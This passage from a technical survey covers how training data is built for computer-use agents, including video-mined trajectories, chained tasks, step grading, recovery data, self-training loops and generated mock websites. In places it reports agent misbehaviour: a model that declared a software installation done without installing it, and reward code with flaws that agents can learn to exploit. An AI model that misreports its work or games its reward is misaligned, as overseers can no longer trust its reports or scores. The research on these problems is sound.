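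VideoAgentTrek (2025) applies the method to computer tutorials, and Video2GUI (2026) also draws on screen recordings. VideoAgentTrek uses one model to find when each action happens and another to extract the details, such as the click position or the typed text. It produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos, more than three times the number of steps in AgentNet. A model trained on these steps before ordinary fine-tuning scored 15.8% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3% for fine-tuning alone. This is a real gain, but both scores are far below those of current agents.

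Some labelling mistakes do little harm. If a person saved a file with Ctrl+S and the model labels it as a click on the Save icon, the student still learns a valid way to save. A label that places a click a few pixels from its true position also does little harm if it is still on the same button.

Delays and edits cause more trouble. If a page takes three seconds to load and the person moves the mouse meanwhile, the model may attribute the new page to the wrong action. A cut in the video can make two screens look consecutive when several clicks separated them, so no single action would explain the change. Clicks with no visible effect may be lost. The pipeline also has to use a frame from before the cursor reaches the target, as with AgentNet.

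### Chaining easy subtasks into hard ones

Tutorials and videos mostly cover short procedures. To get longer tasks, *AgentSynth* has a model propose a simple task on a Linux desktop, based on a randomly chosen persona. An agent attempts it in at most ten steps, and a judge checks the result. Another model then uses the current screen and the tasks so far to propose a follow-up. After up to six rounds, a final model summarises the whole sequence as one task.

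Suppose the persona is a teacher planning a school trip. The subtasks might be to look up a museum's opening hours, type them into a document, find the ticket price, add it to a spreadsheet, calculate the total for 30 pupils, and copy the total into the document. The summary would be something like "Write a short plan for a museum trip for 30 pupils, with opening hours and total ticket cost."

The method relies on what the paper calls *information asymmetry*. The agent that generates the data gets one small task at a time and sees the next only after finishing the current one. An agent that later attempts the summary of those tasks has to work out all the parts and complete them in a single run. The generator can therefore correctly demonstrate a task that it would probably fail if given the whole task at once.

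A task at difficulty level k summarizes the first k subtasks. Of the 50 tasks at each level, OpenAI's o4-mini completed nine (18%) at level 1 and two (4%) at level 6. GPT-5.1's completion rate, using a framework that added planning and self-checking, fell from 62% to 14%. These models are from 2025 and newer agents would do better, so the size of the drop is more informative than the scores.

A control experiment supports the asymmetry argument. When a model wrote long tasks in one go, the agent completed only 11% of the hardest group, and those were fairly easy, since GPT-5.1 solved 48% of them. Building tasks up from subtasks produced a full trajectory 52% of the time at level 6, and GPT-5.1 solved only 14% of the resulting tasks.

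Length alone could explain the drop, so it doesn't show that the long tasks need clever planning. If GPT-5.1 had a 62% chance on each of six independent subtasks, it would complete all six about 6% of the time, which is less than the 14% it managed. Some tasks may also be faulty. People completed only 70% of a sample of 20 tasks at level 6, and a summary can easily leave out a detail that the judge checks for.

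Each follow-up only has to make sense after the one before, so the chain as a whole can become incoherent, but human reviewers found the subtasks coherent in 90 of 100 sampled tasks. A bigger limitation is that the experiments only test agents on the tasks and don't train any on the trajectories. The dataset has therefore not yet been shown to work as training data, though hard tasks with known solutions seem promising for that purpose.

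### Branching from runs that worked

*ANCHOR* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from successful runs so that a model has less to invent. The team had strong agents solve 117 tasks from OSWorld and 51 from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. People then checked that each run met the goal, took no obvious detours and did no damage. For each task, the team kept the shortest run that passed.

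GPT-5.1 looks through each run for three to five *branch points*, where a new window opens or new content appears, and proposes other tasks that could continue from there. The pipeline replays the run up to the branch point, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries on with the new task. For example, a run that opened LibreOffice's Options dialog to change one setting can branch into turning on automatic saving every three minutes, or into changing any of the dialog's other settings. This yielded 1,777 trajectories, which averaged 17 steps and cost $0.47 each.

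They compared this with other data on OSWorld tasks that they had not used as starting points, with the same number of trajectories for each method:

| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| Human recordings from AgentNet | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Goals from the opening screenshot | 5.6% | 17.8% |
| Branches from checked runs | 7.9% | 20.6% |

The branches do better for both models, for a third model, and on Windows. The margins are small. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 214 tasks, so the lead over goals from the opening screenshot is five tasks for one model and six for the other. The starting runs also come from the same benchmark as the test, which gives the method an advantage over AgentNet's recordings of people's own computers.

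The differences in the ablation are even smaller. When Wei and colleagues removed their step-level filtering, which drops steps that don't fit the task, scores on the three models fell from 20.6% to 19.2%, from 7.9% to 7.0%, and from 7.0% to 6.5%. These drops amount to three tasks, two tasks and one task. All three scores fell, but one training run with a different random seed could plausibly produce changes of that size. Most of the benefit over the alternatives must come from something else, and branching is the most likely source.

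### Planning over a map of the app

Branching stays close to existing runs. *SEE* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead explores a phone app and builds a graph in which screens are points and actions are the links between them. To create a task, the pipeline samples several screens, a language model arranges them into subgoals and writes an overall instruction, and a standard search algorithm finds a route through the graph. One example task is to pick a hotel in Weihai, going through the destination list, the date picker, the filters and the hotel's details page. The training set has 3,237 trajectories averaging 14.8 steps.

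The pipeline must recognise when two screenshots show the same screen. A shopping cart with one item and a cart with two should be the same point on the map, so the pipeline compares stable regions such as the top and bottom bars. On 463 screenshots, this method was 96.9% accurate, against 75.4% for the best alternative. After each action, a *reflection* step checks whether the result makes sense, and the pipeline keeps only the links that pass. A separate model audited about 1,000 links and marked 29.6% of them as wrong without reflection and 11.1% with it.

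That is a big improvement, but an error rate of 11.1% is still high for long routes. If errors were independent and routes used all links equally, only about 17% of 15-step routes would have no wrong link. Ignoring the contents of a screen can also make a route inconsistent. If the pipeline joins stored transitions without rerunning the full route, the cart might hold two items at one step and none at the next, even though no action removed them.

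Other ablations tested how the system explores an app. In the workplace app DingTalk, the full system reached 80% of the documented core functions in 397 steps. It needed 562 steps without its preference for meaningful elements and 594 without its preference for navigation bars. Without its penalty for repeated choices, it did not reliably reach 80%. None of these ablations measured the effect on a trained agent.

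Fan and colleagues report training results only as scores on individual steps. Qwen3-VL-4B's score rose from 62.6% to 77.3% on new apps from the same pipeline, and from 60.1% to 67.8% on AndroidControl's high-level tasks. UI-Genie 7B, a model already trained for phone use, gained only 1.5 points on the same AndroidControl tasks.

The instructions can be very strange. One asks the agent to go from a live-streaming app's home page to an identity check through "discovery, search, profile access, and identity verification," and its subgoals include browsing trending videos. A user who wanted to verify their identity wouldn't ask for that, and the wording just lists the screens on the route. The student still practices finding buttons on crowded screens, which may be why the data helps. But it gets little practice at the harder part of a real request, working out the route when the user mentions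 only the destination.

### When the goal changes to fit the run

Several of these pipelines also rewrite a goal after the agent has missed it. In *ANCHOR*, if the task calls for font size 20 and the agent picks 19, a model can change the task to 19. *AgentSynth* rewrites partly completed subtasks to describe what the agent achieved, and *GUI-ReWalk* replaces goals when the agent gets stuck. Reinforcement-learning researchers have used a similar method, called hindsight experience replay, since 2017.

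If a run sets the font to 19, changing its goal to match produces a correct demonstration, and throwing the run away would waste money. But the rest of the recording may not fit the new goal. If the agent wrote "I'll select 20" just before it clicked 19, the thought now contradicts both the goal and the action. A pipeline that changes only the goal would teach the student to act against its own reasoning. Wei and colleagues limit this by generating new reasoning for the steps a run inherits and checking the later steps against the final task.

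Rewriting also makes the judge's approval less meaningful, because a description based on a run tends to match it. In *ANCHOR* the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B, writes the final description and judges whether the run satisfies it. When people reviewed 100 runs that had passed, they agreed with 87 of the verdicts, and the paper describes most of the other 13 as minor, borderline cases. Small discrepancies are hard for judges in general. *AgentSynth* altered successful runs so that they narrowly missed the goal, for example by saving a file under an almost correct name, and its judge accepted 12% of them.

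The most harmful case is a goal that was impossible from the start. If a task mentions a file that doesn't exist, *ANCHOR* can substitute a feasible task, and the student then gets no example of an agent reporting the missing file. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, give their agent a separate action for declaring a task infeasible. This action accounts for 23% of the actions that end a task on desktops and 7% on phones, which suggests that goals a model generates from a screen are often impossible.

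## What is done with an agent's mistakes?

Rewriting the goal can make a run usable if it ended in the wrong place, but many mistakes happen in the middle of a run. An agent might open the wrong link, go back, scroll past the answer twice and still finish the task. A check on the outcome passes this run, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the student to open the wrong link. Another agent might take 29 correct steps and then save the file in the wrong folder. The check rejects the whole run, including the 29 correct steps.

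### Grading every step

In the successful runs that He and colleagues collected for WebSTAR, fewer than half of the steps were correct. They therefore use *step-level filtering*, which accepts or rejects each action separately. The dataset that He and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 has 267,000 graded steps from the roughly 13,300 attempts that GPT-4o had passed. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, grades each step in four stages:

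1. It describes the recent screenshots, which have the agent's actions marked on them, and a close-up of the spot the agent is acting on.
2. It puts the action into words and considers whether it helps with the task.
3. It proposes three other actions and imagines their results. If one would have been clearly better, the original action loses marks.
4. It gives a score from 0 (an irreversible error or certain failure) to 10 (clearly helpful, with no better option). A score of 5 means partly right.

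A rejected step may therefore be merely inefficient, such as scrolling when the answer is already on the screen.

Training uses the earlier fine-tuning formula with one extra factor:

L(θ) = −E [ Σₙ mₙ log π_θ(tₙ, aₙ | I, Hₙ) ]

The factor mₙ is 1 if step n scored above 5 and 0 otherwise. A bad step adds nothing to the loss, but it stays in the history Hₙ of later steps. If the agent opens the wrong product page at step 7 and goes back at step 8, the student learns to go back from the wrong page without learning to open it. If the pipeline also deleted step 7 from the history, the student would learn to go back for no apparent reason.

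The filtering helped a lot. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites such as Amazon and GitHub, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 29.9% after training on all 97,000 steps from successful runs, and 39.6% after training on only the 46,000 good steps among them. Adding more unfiltered runs soon stopped helping the 7B model, while adding more filtered data continued to help.

He and colleagues also report 47.0% for their filtered 7B model in their main comparison, against 30.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. This comparison is weaker evidence for filtering, because the training tasks came from the training sets of WebVoyager and Mind2Web, and UI-TARS is a general-purpose agent. The filtered 7B model also scored 43.3% in another of the paper's experiments.

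The team rated 100 steps themselves and agreed with the grader, o4-mini, on 73, where chance would give about 50. They considered 11 of the 47 steps it accepted bad, so perhaps a quarter of the filtered data is still bad. It also rejected 16 of the 52 steps they considered good, often because the agent was exploring. Raising the cutoff above 5 doesn't seem to help. With 100,000 training steps in each case, cutoffs of 5, 6 and 8 gave 43.3%, 41.3% and 42.5%, while a cutoff of 2 gave 29.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from removing the clearly bad steps.

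Grading every step with o4-mini is expensive, so He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, StepRM, to reproduce its scores. The training data, WebSCORE, has 200,000 graded steps, half of them good and half bad. They then used each grader to filter a separate pool of steps and trained students on the results:

| Student and benchmark | All steps | Filtered by o4-mini | Filtered by StepRM |
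|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, WebVoyager | 27.0% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| 7B, Online-Mind2Web | 9.5% | 17.3% | 13.0% |
| 32B, WebVoyager | 33.4% | 45.4% | 45.7% |
| 32B, Online-Mind2Web | 13.1% | 16.5% | 15.3% |

He and colleagues describe StepRM as on par with o4-mini. That is about right for the larger student model, but the smaller one loses a noticeable part of the gain. StepRM was also trained on o4-mini's scores, so it probably shares many of its misjudgements.

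OpenAI's agent doesn't reveal its reasoning, so a model wrote a thought for each step afterwards. Each thought describes the relevant part of the screen, explains why the action helps and states the action in words. On Mind2Web-Live, another test on live websites, these thoughts lowered the 7B model's success on a single attempt from 23.0% to 17.0%, but raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts from 28.4% to 38.6%. He and colleagues interpret the increase as greater reliability. But the model failed more often on any given attempt, so a better reading is that its attempts became more varied.

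### Adding actions that nobody tried

Many steps also have more than one good action, and a recording shows only one of them. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2026) started with 312 human trajectories and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to propose nine alternative actions for each step. If the person saved a document by clicking an icon, for example, Claude might suggest pressing Ctrl+S or opening the File menu. This produced about 27,000 training examples for the model PC Agent-E.

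*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* reports that the model's score rose from 14.9% to 36.0% on WindowsAgentArena-V2, the team's revised version of the Windows benchmark. Training on the human actions alone raised the score by only 15% in relative terms, which would put it at about 17%. Some of the difference could be due to the amount of data, since the alternatives made the dataset about ten times larger. On OSWorld, which runs on Linux, the gain was much smaller, from 11.1% to 14.9%.

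The pipeline never carries out the alternatives, so their consequences are unknown. The next screenshot in the recording shows only what the human's action did. A misplaced click therefore goes unnoticed, as with the unperformed clicks in *TongUI*. The training data also doesn't show the student where a good alternative leads. The student may learn to open the File menu, but the next example starts from the screen the person reached by clicking the icon.

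Despite this, PC Agent-E scored 10% higher than Claude in relative terms, and training on the human trajectories with alternatives worked better than training directly on Claude's own runs. A student can therefore outperform its teacher even when the teacher's actions aren't filtered. One likely reason is that the person's actions kept the task progressing, so Claude only had to choose one sensible action from a good position, whereas in its own runs it had to reach that position first.

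### Learning to recover

Those good positions are also a weakness, because an agent in use will sometimes end up in bad ones. An agent that has seen only competent work has no examples of what to do after opening the wrong file. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), a study of language-model agents in general, reports uncorrected earlier errors in only 14–19% of the histories that teachers produced, compared with 83–85% of those from students.

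Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured how well computer-use agents recover from mistakes. They collected failed runs from 12 agents on OSWorld, and human experts found the step where each run went wrong. Their benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, replays a run past the mistake and then has a new agent take over. OpenCUA-32B, from the project that recorded AgentNet, completed 45.5% of tasks when it took over from a correct start and 25.9% when it took over five steps after a mistake. It recognised that something was wrong in about half of the cases.

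They also compared these failures with the errors in existing training data, including AgentNet's human recordings. The errors in the data were mostly slips that were obvious at once, such as a click that did nothing. The agents' own errors more often involved a bad plan or a false belief about what they had already done, and could take several steps to become visible. These were also the hardest to recover from. (Interruptions by the interface itself, such as pop-ups, are a separate problem.)

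A simple way to add errors is to alter good data. *Ferret-UI Lite* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025), a report on Apple's 3-billion-parameter agent, replaces a correct action in a clean trajectory with a wrong one. In one example, the agent should end the task but swipes instead, as if it were stuck. A model then generates the steps to recover. The weakness is that the developers choose the mistakes, and an agent may rarely make them.

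Yang and colleagues therefore also collect runs that contain natural errors. One model sets tasks of increasing difficulty, another plans, a third carries out each step, and a critic gives feedback that the planner can use to change course. A judge removes poor runs, but the rest still contain wrong actions and changes of plan that human demonstrations lack. Yang and colleagues found that the synthetic data, including these runs, improved navigation significantly. However, the finished agent, a small model, completed only 28.0% of AndroidWorld tasks and 19.8% of OSWorld tasks, so the data was not enough to make it good at long tasks.

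Bu and colleagues search for mistakes more systematically with a method called RoTS. It starts with four attempts at a task and stores them as a tree, so it can return to any step by replaying the earlier actions. In successful runs, it returns to steps where the agent often proposes a wrong action and has the agent try again, which produces new kinds of failure. In failed runs, a model finds the mistake, compares the run with neighbouring runs and writes advice, which an agent uses to continue from the bad state. The training data includes good steps from failed runs as well as successful ones, so the 29 steps are no longer wasted.

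They tested the value of these recoveries by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four datasets of 100,000 steps each:

| Training data | Success after an error | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps without reflection on errors | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90% the same, 10% human reflection on errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90% the same, 10% recoveries from agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| All from agents, 10% of it recoveries | 22.1% | 21.4% |

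Replacing a tenth of the data nearly doubled success after an error, which is the clearest evidence that agents need training on the kinds of mistakes agents make. Bu and colleagues generated their data on the same base operating-system images as the benchmarks, though with different tasks and files, so part of the gain over recordings from people's own computers may come from familiarity with those systems.

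Recovery data worked best at a 10% share. At 30%, the OSWorld score fell to 14.8%, lower than with no recovery data. The finished models also sometimes spent too many steps checking their own work, perhaps because frequent mistakes in the training data taught them to look for errors even when nothing was wrong.

### Training on the agent's own attempts

An agent's typical mistakes change as it improves, so recoveries collected from an earlier version become less relevant. One response is to repeat the process, collecting new attempts from the current model and turning them into the next round of training data.

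*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at the Chinese company Meituan. A model writes tasks together with verifiers, and the agent first learns the available actions and a format for its reasoning from about 1,000 good trajectories. Each round then has two parts.

The first is *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. The agent attempts each task several times, with more attempts on tasks it solves only sometimes, and the pipeline keeps the runs that pass the verifier. A judge excludes redundant steps from training, much as in WebSTAR. For impossible tasks, the pipeline removes all intermediate actions and keeps only the reasoning and the final declaration of failure.

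In the second part, a model compares a failed run with a successful one to find the first step where the screens are equivalent but the actions differ. Suppose the task is to hide a spreadsheet column and the failed run deletes it. The pipeline creates two pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse option. In the first pair, hiding the column is better than deleting it. The second pair starts after the deletion, when noticing that the column is gone and planning a repair is better than carrying on. The comparison is imperfect because two runs can also take different actions while both are still on track to succeed.

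The model then learns from the pairs by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log (π_θ(w) / π_ref(w)) − β log (π_θ(l) / π_ref(l)) ) ]

Here w is the better thought and action, l is the worse one, and all the probabilities depend on the same history and screen. π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training began, β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. Ordinary fine-tuning can only leave a deletion like this one out of the training data, whereas DPO makes the model less likely to produce it.

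EvoCUA-32B reached 56.7% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 41.0% for the model it started from. A revised set of actions contributed 4.8 points of the gain, and the initial trajectories contributed 2.6. The first full round of fine-tuning and DPO added 6.3 points, and the second added 1.9. On OpenCUA-72B, the two rounds added 6.7 and 1.8 points. For both models, the second round added less than a third as much as the first.

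Xue and colleagues also ran three rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning alone, on an early version of their OpenCUA-72B model:

| Round | Training samples | Total gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 226,000, continuing from round 1's model | 6.8 points |
| 3 | 1 million from all rounds, restarting from OpenCUA-72B | 8.1 points |

The third round used more than four times as much data as the second and added only 1.3 points. The amount of data grew each time, so it is also unclear how much the repetition itself helped. A million samples from the original model would be a useful comparison.

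*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) uses more outside material, starting with tutorial videos from which a strong model extracts tasks and actions. It breaks these into small reusable operations and combines them into new tasks with verifiers. An agent attempts the tasks, and the team trains a model on the successful runs. The team then collects more data for the applications and subjects where the model is weakest. After three rounds of SFT, it finishes with reinforcement learning.

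When a run fails, the system estimates where it first went wrong, restores a snapshot of the machine from just before that point, and lets the agent try again with feedback. The feedback describes the problem without giving the solution, so that the agent doesn't depend on information the student model will lack. On tasks that combined 40 operations across three applications, the success rate was 49.8% with this method and 14.6% when the agent started again from the beginning each time.

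The final trajectory contains only the successful branch. This makes it efficient to learn from, but it omits the mistake and the chance to learn how to repair it, which is nearly the opposite of what Bu and colleagues do. The reinforcement-learning stage may compensate, since the model has to deal with its own errors during full attempts.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-27B, the starting model | CUA-Master-27B |
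|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (partial score) | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| WeaveBench | 13.5 | 43.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1.3 | 25.0 |

The last two benchmarks also let the agent type commands directly. Yu and colleagues report that scores rose from round to round, and that reinforcement learning added about 15 points each on OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam. The remaining gains, roughly 21 points on OSWorld 2.0 and 9 on Agents' Last Exam, came from the three rounds of SFT. For comparison, Qwen3.8-27B, a newer general model of the same size, scored 81.2 on OSWorld-Verified and 36.5 on OSWorld 2.0, but only 14.1 on WeaveBench.

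### Drift and narrowing

If each round of a loop like this continues from the last round's model, it can reinforce bad habits, which can survive even after better data arrives. Yu and colleagues therefore restart every round of SFT from the same base checkpoint and train on all the data so far, which grew from 63,000 tasks to 101,000 and then 115,000. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes the same precaution against "inherited optimization drift", along with refreshing the data with demonstrations from updated teachers, new human trajectories and more examples from weak areas.

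Restarting clears the model's learned habits but doesn't remove errors from the training data, and more than half of CUA-Master's final SFT set still comes from the first round. Yu and colleagues don't compare restarting with continued training, so the benefit of restarting is plausible but unmeasured.

Xue and colleagues observed some of these faults. Without strict filtering of redundant steps, their agents clicked the same spot endlessly or gave conflicting actions for the same screen. Too many examples ending in success made the agents stop early, and too few left them unable to stop. They recommend training only on data from the current model because they hypothesize that older data pushes training in a harmful direction.

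Training only on successful runs can narrow an agent's behavior even when the filter makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent uses a menu half the time and a keyboard shortcut the other half, and the menu succeeds in 90% of runs and the shortcut in 60%. The menu then accounts for 60% of the successful runs. If each new model copies the proportions in its training data, the menu's share rises to 69% after the second round and 77% after the third. This shift raises the success rate overall but hurts the agent in programs where only the shortcut works. The filter also removes every run of a task that the agent never solves.

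Tutorial videos counter this by adding tasks the model wouldn't have invented. Using a stronger model in the pipeline also seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues used the current version of CUA-Master to annotate the next round's data, the gains were limited, while stronger annotators consistently produced larger gains. Much of the improvement therefore depends on knowledge from outside the loop. Their evidence of diversity is a map showing that the tasks cover a wide area, but it doesn't show whether the agent's ways of solving them have narrowed.

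Narrowing has been measured better in other kinds of models. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), a language model lost 60% of its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, over four rounds of training on its own answers. The causes were a sampling method that cut off unlikely words and a second pass over each answer. Entropy stayed flat when both were removed, so some narrowing is avoidable. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a coding agent with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent had learned all of the teacher's types of action but relied more heavily on a few of them.

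Performance can also collapse. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied text-based agents that learn from a copy of themselves given extra information, such as a summary of the run. With one such method, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose from 57.0% to 66.7% in the first cycle, then fell to 41.4% by the third. Training only on successful runs gave steadier results, with success rates of 60.4%, 61.2% and 63.8% over the three cycles. Each cycle continued from the previous model, so the results don't show whether restarting from the original model would have prevented the collapse.

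There is much less evidence of lost diversity in computer-use agents. If training had badly narrowed EvoCUA's range of solutions, its lead over the starting model should vanish when both get many attempts at each task, because the starting model's greater variety would then help it. EvoCUA-32B kept a lead, which peaked at 4.9 points with 16 attempts. That is reassuring, but it is much smaller than the 15.7-point lead in the main results, where each model had one attempt. Unless the two figures come from different versions of the model, training mostly made EvoCUA more consistent on tasks that the starting model could already solve occasionally.

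## Why train on copies of websites and applications, and how are they built?

The training loops in the last section depend on an agent making many attempts, and reinforcement learning usually needs several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. This is rarely possible with live software. For example, a training program can't make a real shop cancel an order and restock the item before the next attempt.

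A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why the starting point matters. The agent attempts a task several times, and training compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in a group of four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, Aᵢ is about 1.7 for the successful attempt and about −0.6 for each of the others. But if the successful attempt bought the last blue mug in stock, and later attempts failed because the shop had run out, training would discourage their actions even if they were sensible.

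Websites also change and block automated visitors. *WebHarbor*, a project that rebuilds websites for training (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and that 22% of the tasks in WebVoyager were out of date. For much the same reasons, He and colleagues had to drop 37% of their web tasks. A live shop's records are also hidden, so nobody outside the shop can check what a click on "Add to cart" changed (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *AutoWebWorld*).

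An agent that learns by trial and error on live websites will sometimes book the wrong hotel or send a half-written message to a stranger. The main live-web benchmarks consist almost entirely of tasks where such mistakes can't happen. None of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web requires a login, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 does. An agent that trained only on tasks like these would get no practice at paying, booking or changing an account, where mistakes do the most harm.

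Safety is another reason to avoid live sites. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its top models now train on a cached web, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). Saved pages are enough for tasks that only require reading, but pressing "Buy" on a saved page does nothing, so computer-use training also needs working copies of sites and applications.

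### Building only what the tasks need

Language models can write a convincing web page, but they struggle with a whole site. If a model writes the pages separately, the product page may save an item in a format that the basket page can't read. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *INFINITEWEB*, avoid this by deriving the whole site from its tasks. Their system starts with a short phrase, such as "online bookstore website", and a screenshot of a real site to set the visual style. It then uses GPT-5 to do the following:

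1. Write tasks that a visitor to such a site might have, such as buying a laptop for under $500 from an electronics shop.
2. Work out which records the site needs (products, baskets, orders), which pages, and which functions all the pages will share.
3. Fill the site with data that makes the tasks possible. If a task asks for products under $50, the catalogue must include some.
4. Write the functions and tests for them, and revise the code until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts. If the only products under $50 cost $29.99 and $45.00, a search for products under $50 must return exactly those two.
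5. Write the pages, using colours, fonts and spacing from the screenshot.
6. Write an evaluator for each task.

The evaluator is a verifier that gives partial credit. It reads the data that the site stores in the browser and extra markers that the site's code records at important steps. For a purchase, these steps might be searching, opening a product, adding it to the basket and checking out.

Partial credit helps because GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt at it gets the same score. Zhang and colleagues ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B four times on each of 4,000 tasks. The four scores differed on 174 tasks with pass-or-fail scoring and on 767 with partial credit.

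A site costs about $1.93 and takes about 20 minutes to generate. Training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 600 tasks raised its score from 23.0% to 28.7% on Online-Mind2Web, from 24.5% to 31.4% on OSWorld, and from 6.4% to 10.3% on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark. The OSWorld gain is surprising because most OSWorld tasks involve desktop programs, and the training used only websites.

One possible explanation is that the training taught the model to persist until it finishes a task, which is useful in any program. Recordings of the runs show that, when asked to install Spotify, the original model searched for it in Ubuntu's software centre and declared the task done without clicking "Install", whereas the trained model completed the installation. The scores for individual programs partly fit this explanation. They rose from 51.9% to 69.2% in GIMP, an image editor, but hardly changed in LibreOffice's spreadsheet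 and presentation programs, where success may depend more on knowing particular menus.

UI-TARS completed 7.4% of tasks on the generated sites. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks are harder than OSWorld's, but faulty sites would also lower the score. On WebGen-Bench, which tests whether generated sites work, their system scored 85.6%, the best of the four systems they compared, but a fair number of functions still didn't work properly.

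### Knowing the correct path in advance

InfiniteWeb's evaluators can check whether a task is finished, but they don't demonstrate how to do it. Wu and colleagues get demonstrations by designing each site as a *finite state machine*, a complete list of the site's possible states and the actions that move it between them. A state consists of the current page and the values that matter there, such as a product's chosen colour. Each action has a precondition that must be true for it to have any effect.

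Here is an invented shop that sells only mugs:

| State | Page | Stored values | Actions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Home | None | Open the mug page → B |
| B | Mug | No colour chosen | Choose blue → C; go home → A |
| C | Mug | Blue chosen | Add to basket → D; buy now → E; go home → A |
| D | Basket | One blue mug | Place order → E |
| E | Confirmation | Order for one blue mug | None (this is the goal) |

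"Add to basket" requires a colour, so clicking it in state B does nothing. The system finds the correct path with *breadth-first search*, which looks at every state one action away from the start, then every state two actions away, and so on. From A, one action leads to B. Two actions lead to C, or back to A, which the search has already visited. Three actions lead to D and E. Since E is the goal, the shortest path is to open the mug page, choose blue and buy now. Going through the basket would take four actions.

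GPT-5.1 writes the state machine, and a further step checks, for example, that the goal is reachable. Gemini 3 Pro then writes the website, giving each button and field a fixed identifier. Each action in the state machine comes with the clicks and keystrokes that perform it, so a script can replay a path through it on the generated site. The script finds each element by its identifier, clicks its centre and saves the screenshots. If any step fails, the system discards the trajectory. Other models then write an instruction to match the path and a thought for each step.

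This produced 11,663 trajectories, averaging 21.9 steps each, on 29 sites. The total cost was about $447, or $0.04 per trajectory. Designing and building all the sites cost only $109, while writing the thoughts cost $272.

The system doesn't need a judge, because the search already establishes that the path reaches the goal. However, the search only guarantees that the trajectory matches the design. If GPT-5.1 omitted the requirement for a delivery address, the system would treat an order without one as correct. The path also contains no mistakes, so the student gets no examples of the recoveries that Bu and colleagues found so useful. And because the instruction is written last, it can read like a list of form entries. One released task, which *WebHarbor* reprints, specifies the traveller's name, email address and card number for a flight booking.

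A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on about 16,000 steps of this data completed 27.4% of WebVoyager tasks when limited to 15 steps per task. Wu and colleagues report that the agent beat all their baselines, and that scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web rose as they added training data.

### Reusing one application for many tasks

Reusing one mock site for hundreds of tasks is less wasteful than building a new one for every few. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds a mock application once and loads different data into it for each task. Its mail application can start with an empty inbox, a few threads about a project deadline, or a huge backlog, without any change to its code. Each session has its own data, so many agents can train on the same application at once without interfering with each other. On a real site, logins, request limits and changing data would prevent this.

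Three agents build each application. A planner researches the real product and writes a specification, a developer writes the code, and a tester clicks on every interactive element and reports differences from the specification. The developer and tester repeat their steps until the application matches the specification.

A task needs an instruction, a starting state and reward code that all fit together. Wang and colleagues found that if one agent sets up the solution and also writes the reward code, the code tends to check how the agent built the solution rather than whether someone has done the task. They therefore split the work. Suppose the instruction is to archive every message about a trip to Lisbon:

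1. One agent writes scripts that create two versions of the mailbox. In the starting version, the Lisbon messages are mixed in with others. In the finished version, they are in the archive.
2. A second agent sees the instruction and both mailboxes, but not the scripts. It breaks the task into smaller criteria and writes code that gives a score from 0 to 1.
3. A third agent sends the other two back to revise their work until, among other conditions, the code distinguishes the finished mailbox from the starting one.
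4. Several models vote on whether the task is clear, feasible and hard to cheat. A strong agent then attempts it, to confirm that it is solvable and that the score tracks success.

Distinguishing the two mailboxes is a weak test on its own. Code that only checked whether the archive contained any messages would pass, but it would also reward an agent for archiving the whole inbox. The last step is meant to catch such cases, though reward code that passes every check can still have flaws that an agent learns to exploit.

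The dataset contains 32,112 tasks across 94 mock web applications and 16 desktop programs. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 3,578 successful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the tasks:

| Base model | OSWorld-Verified, before and after | WebArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |

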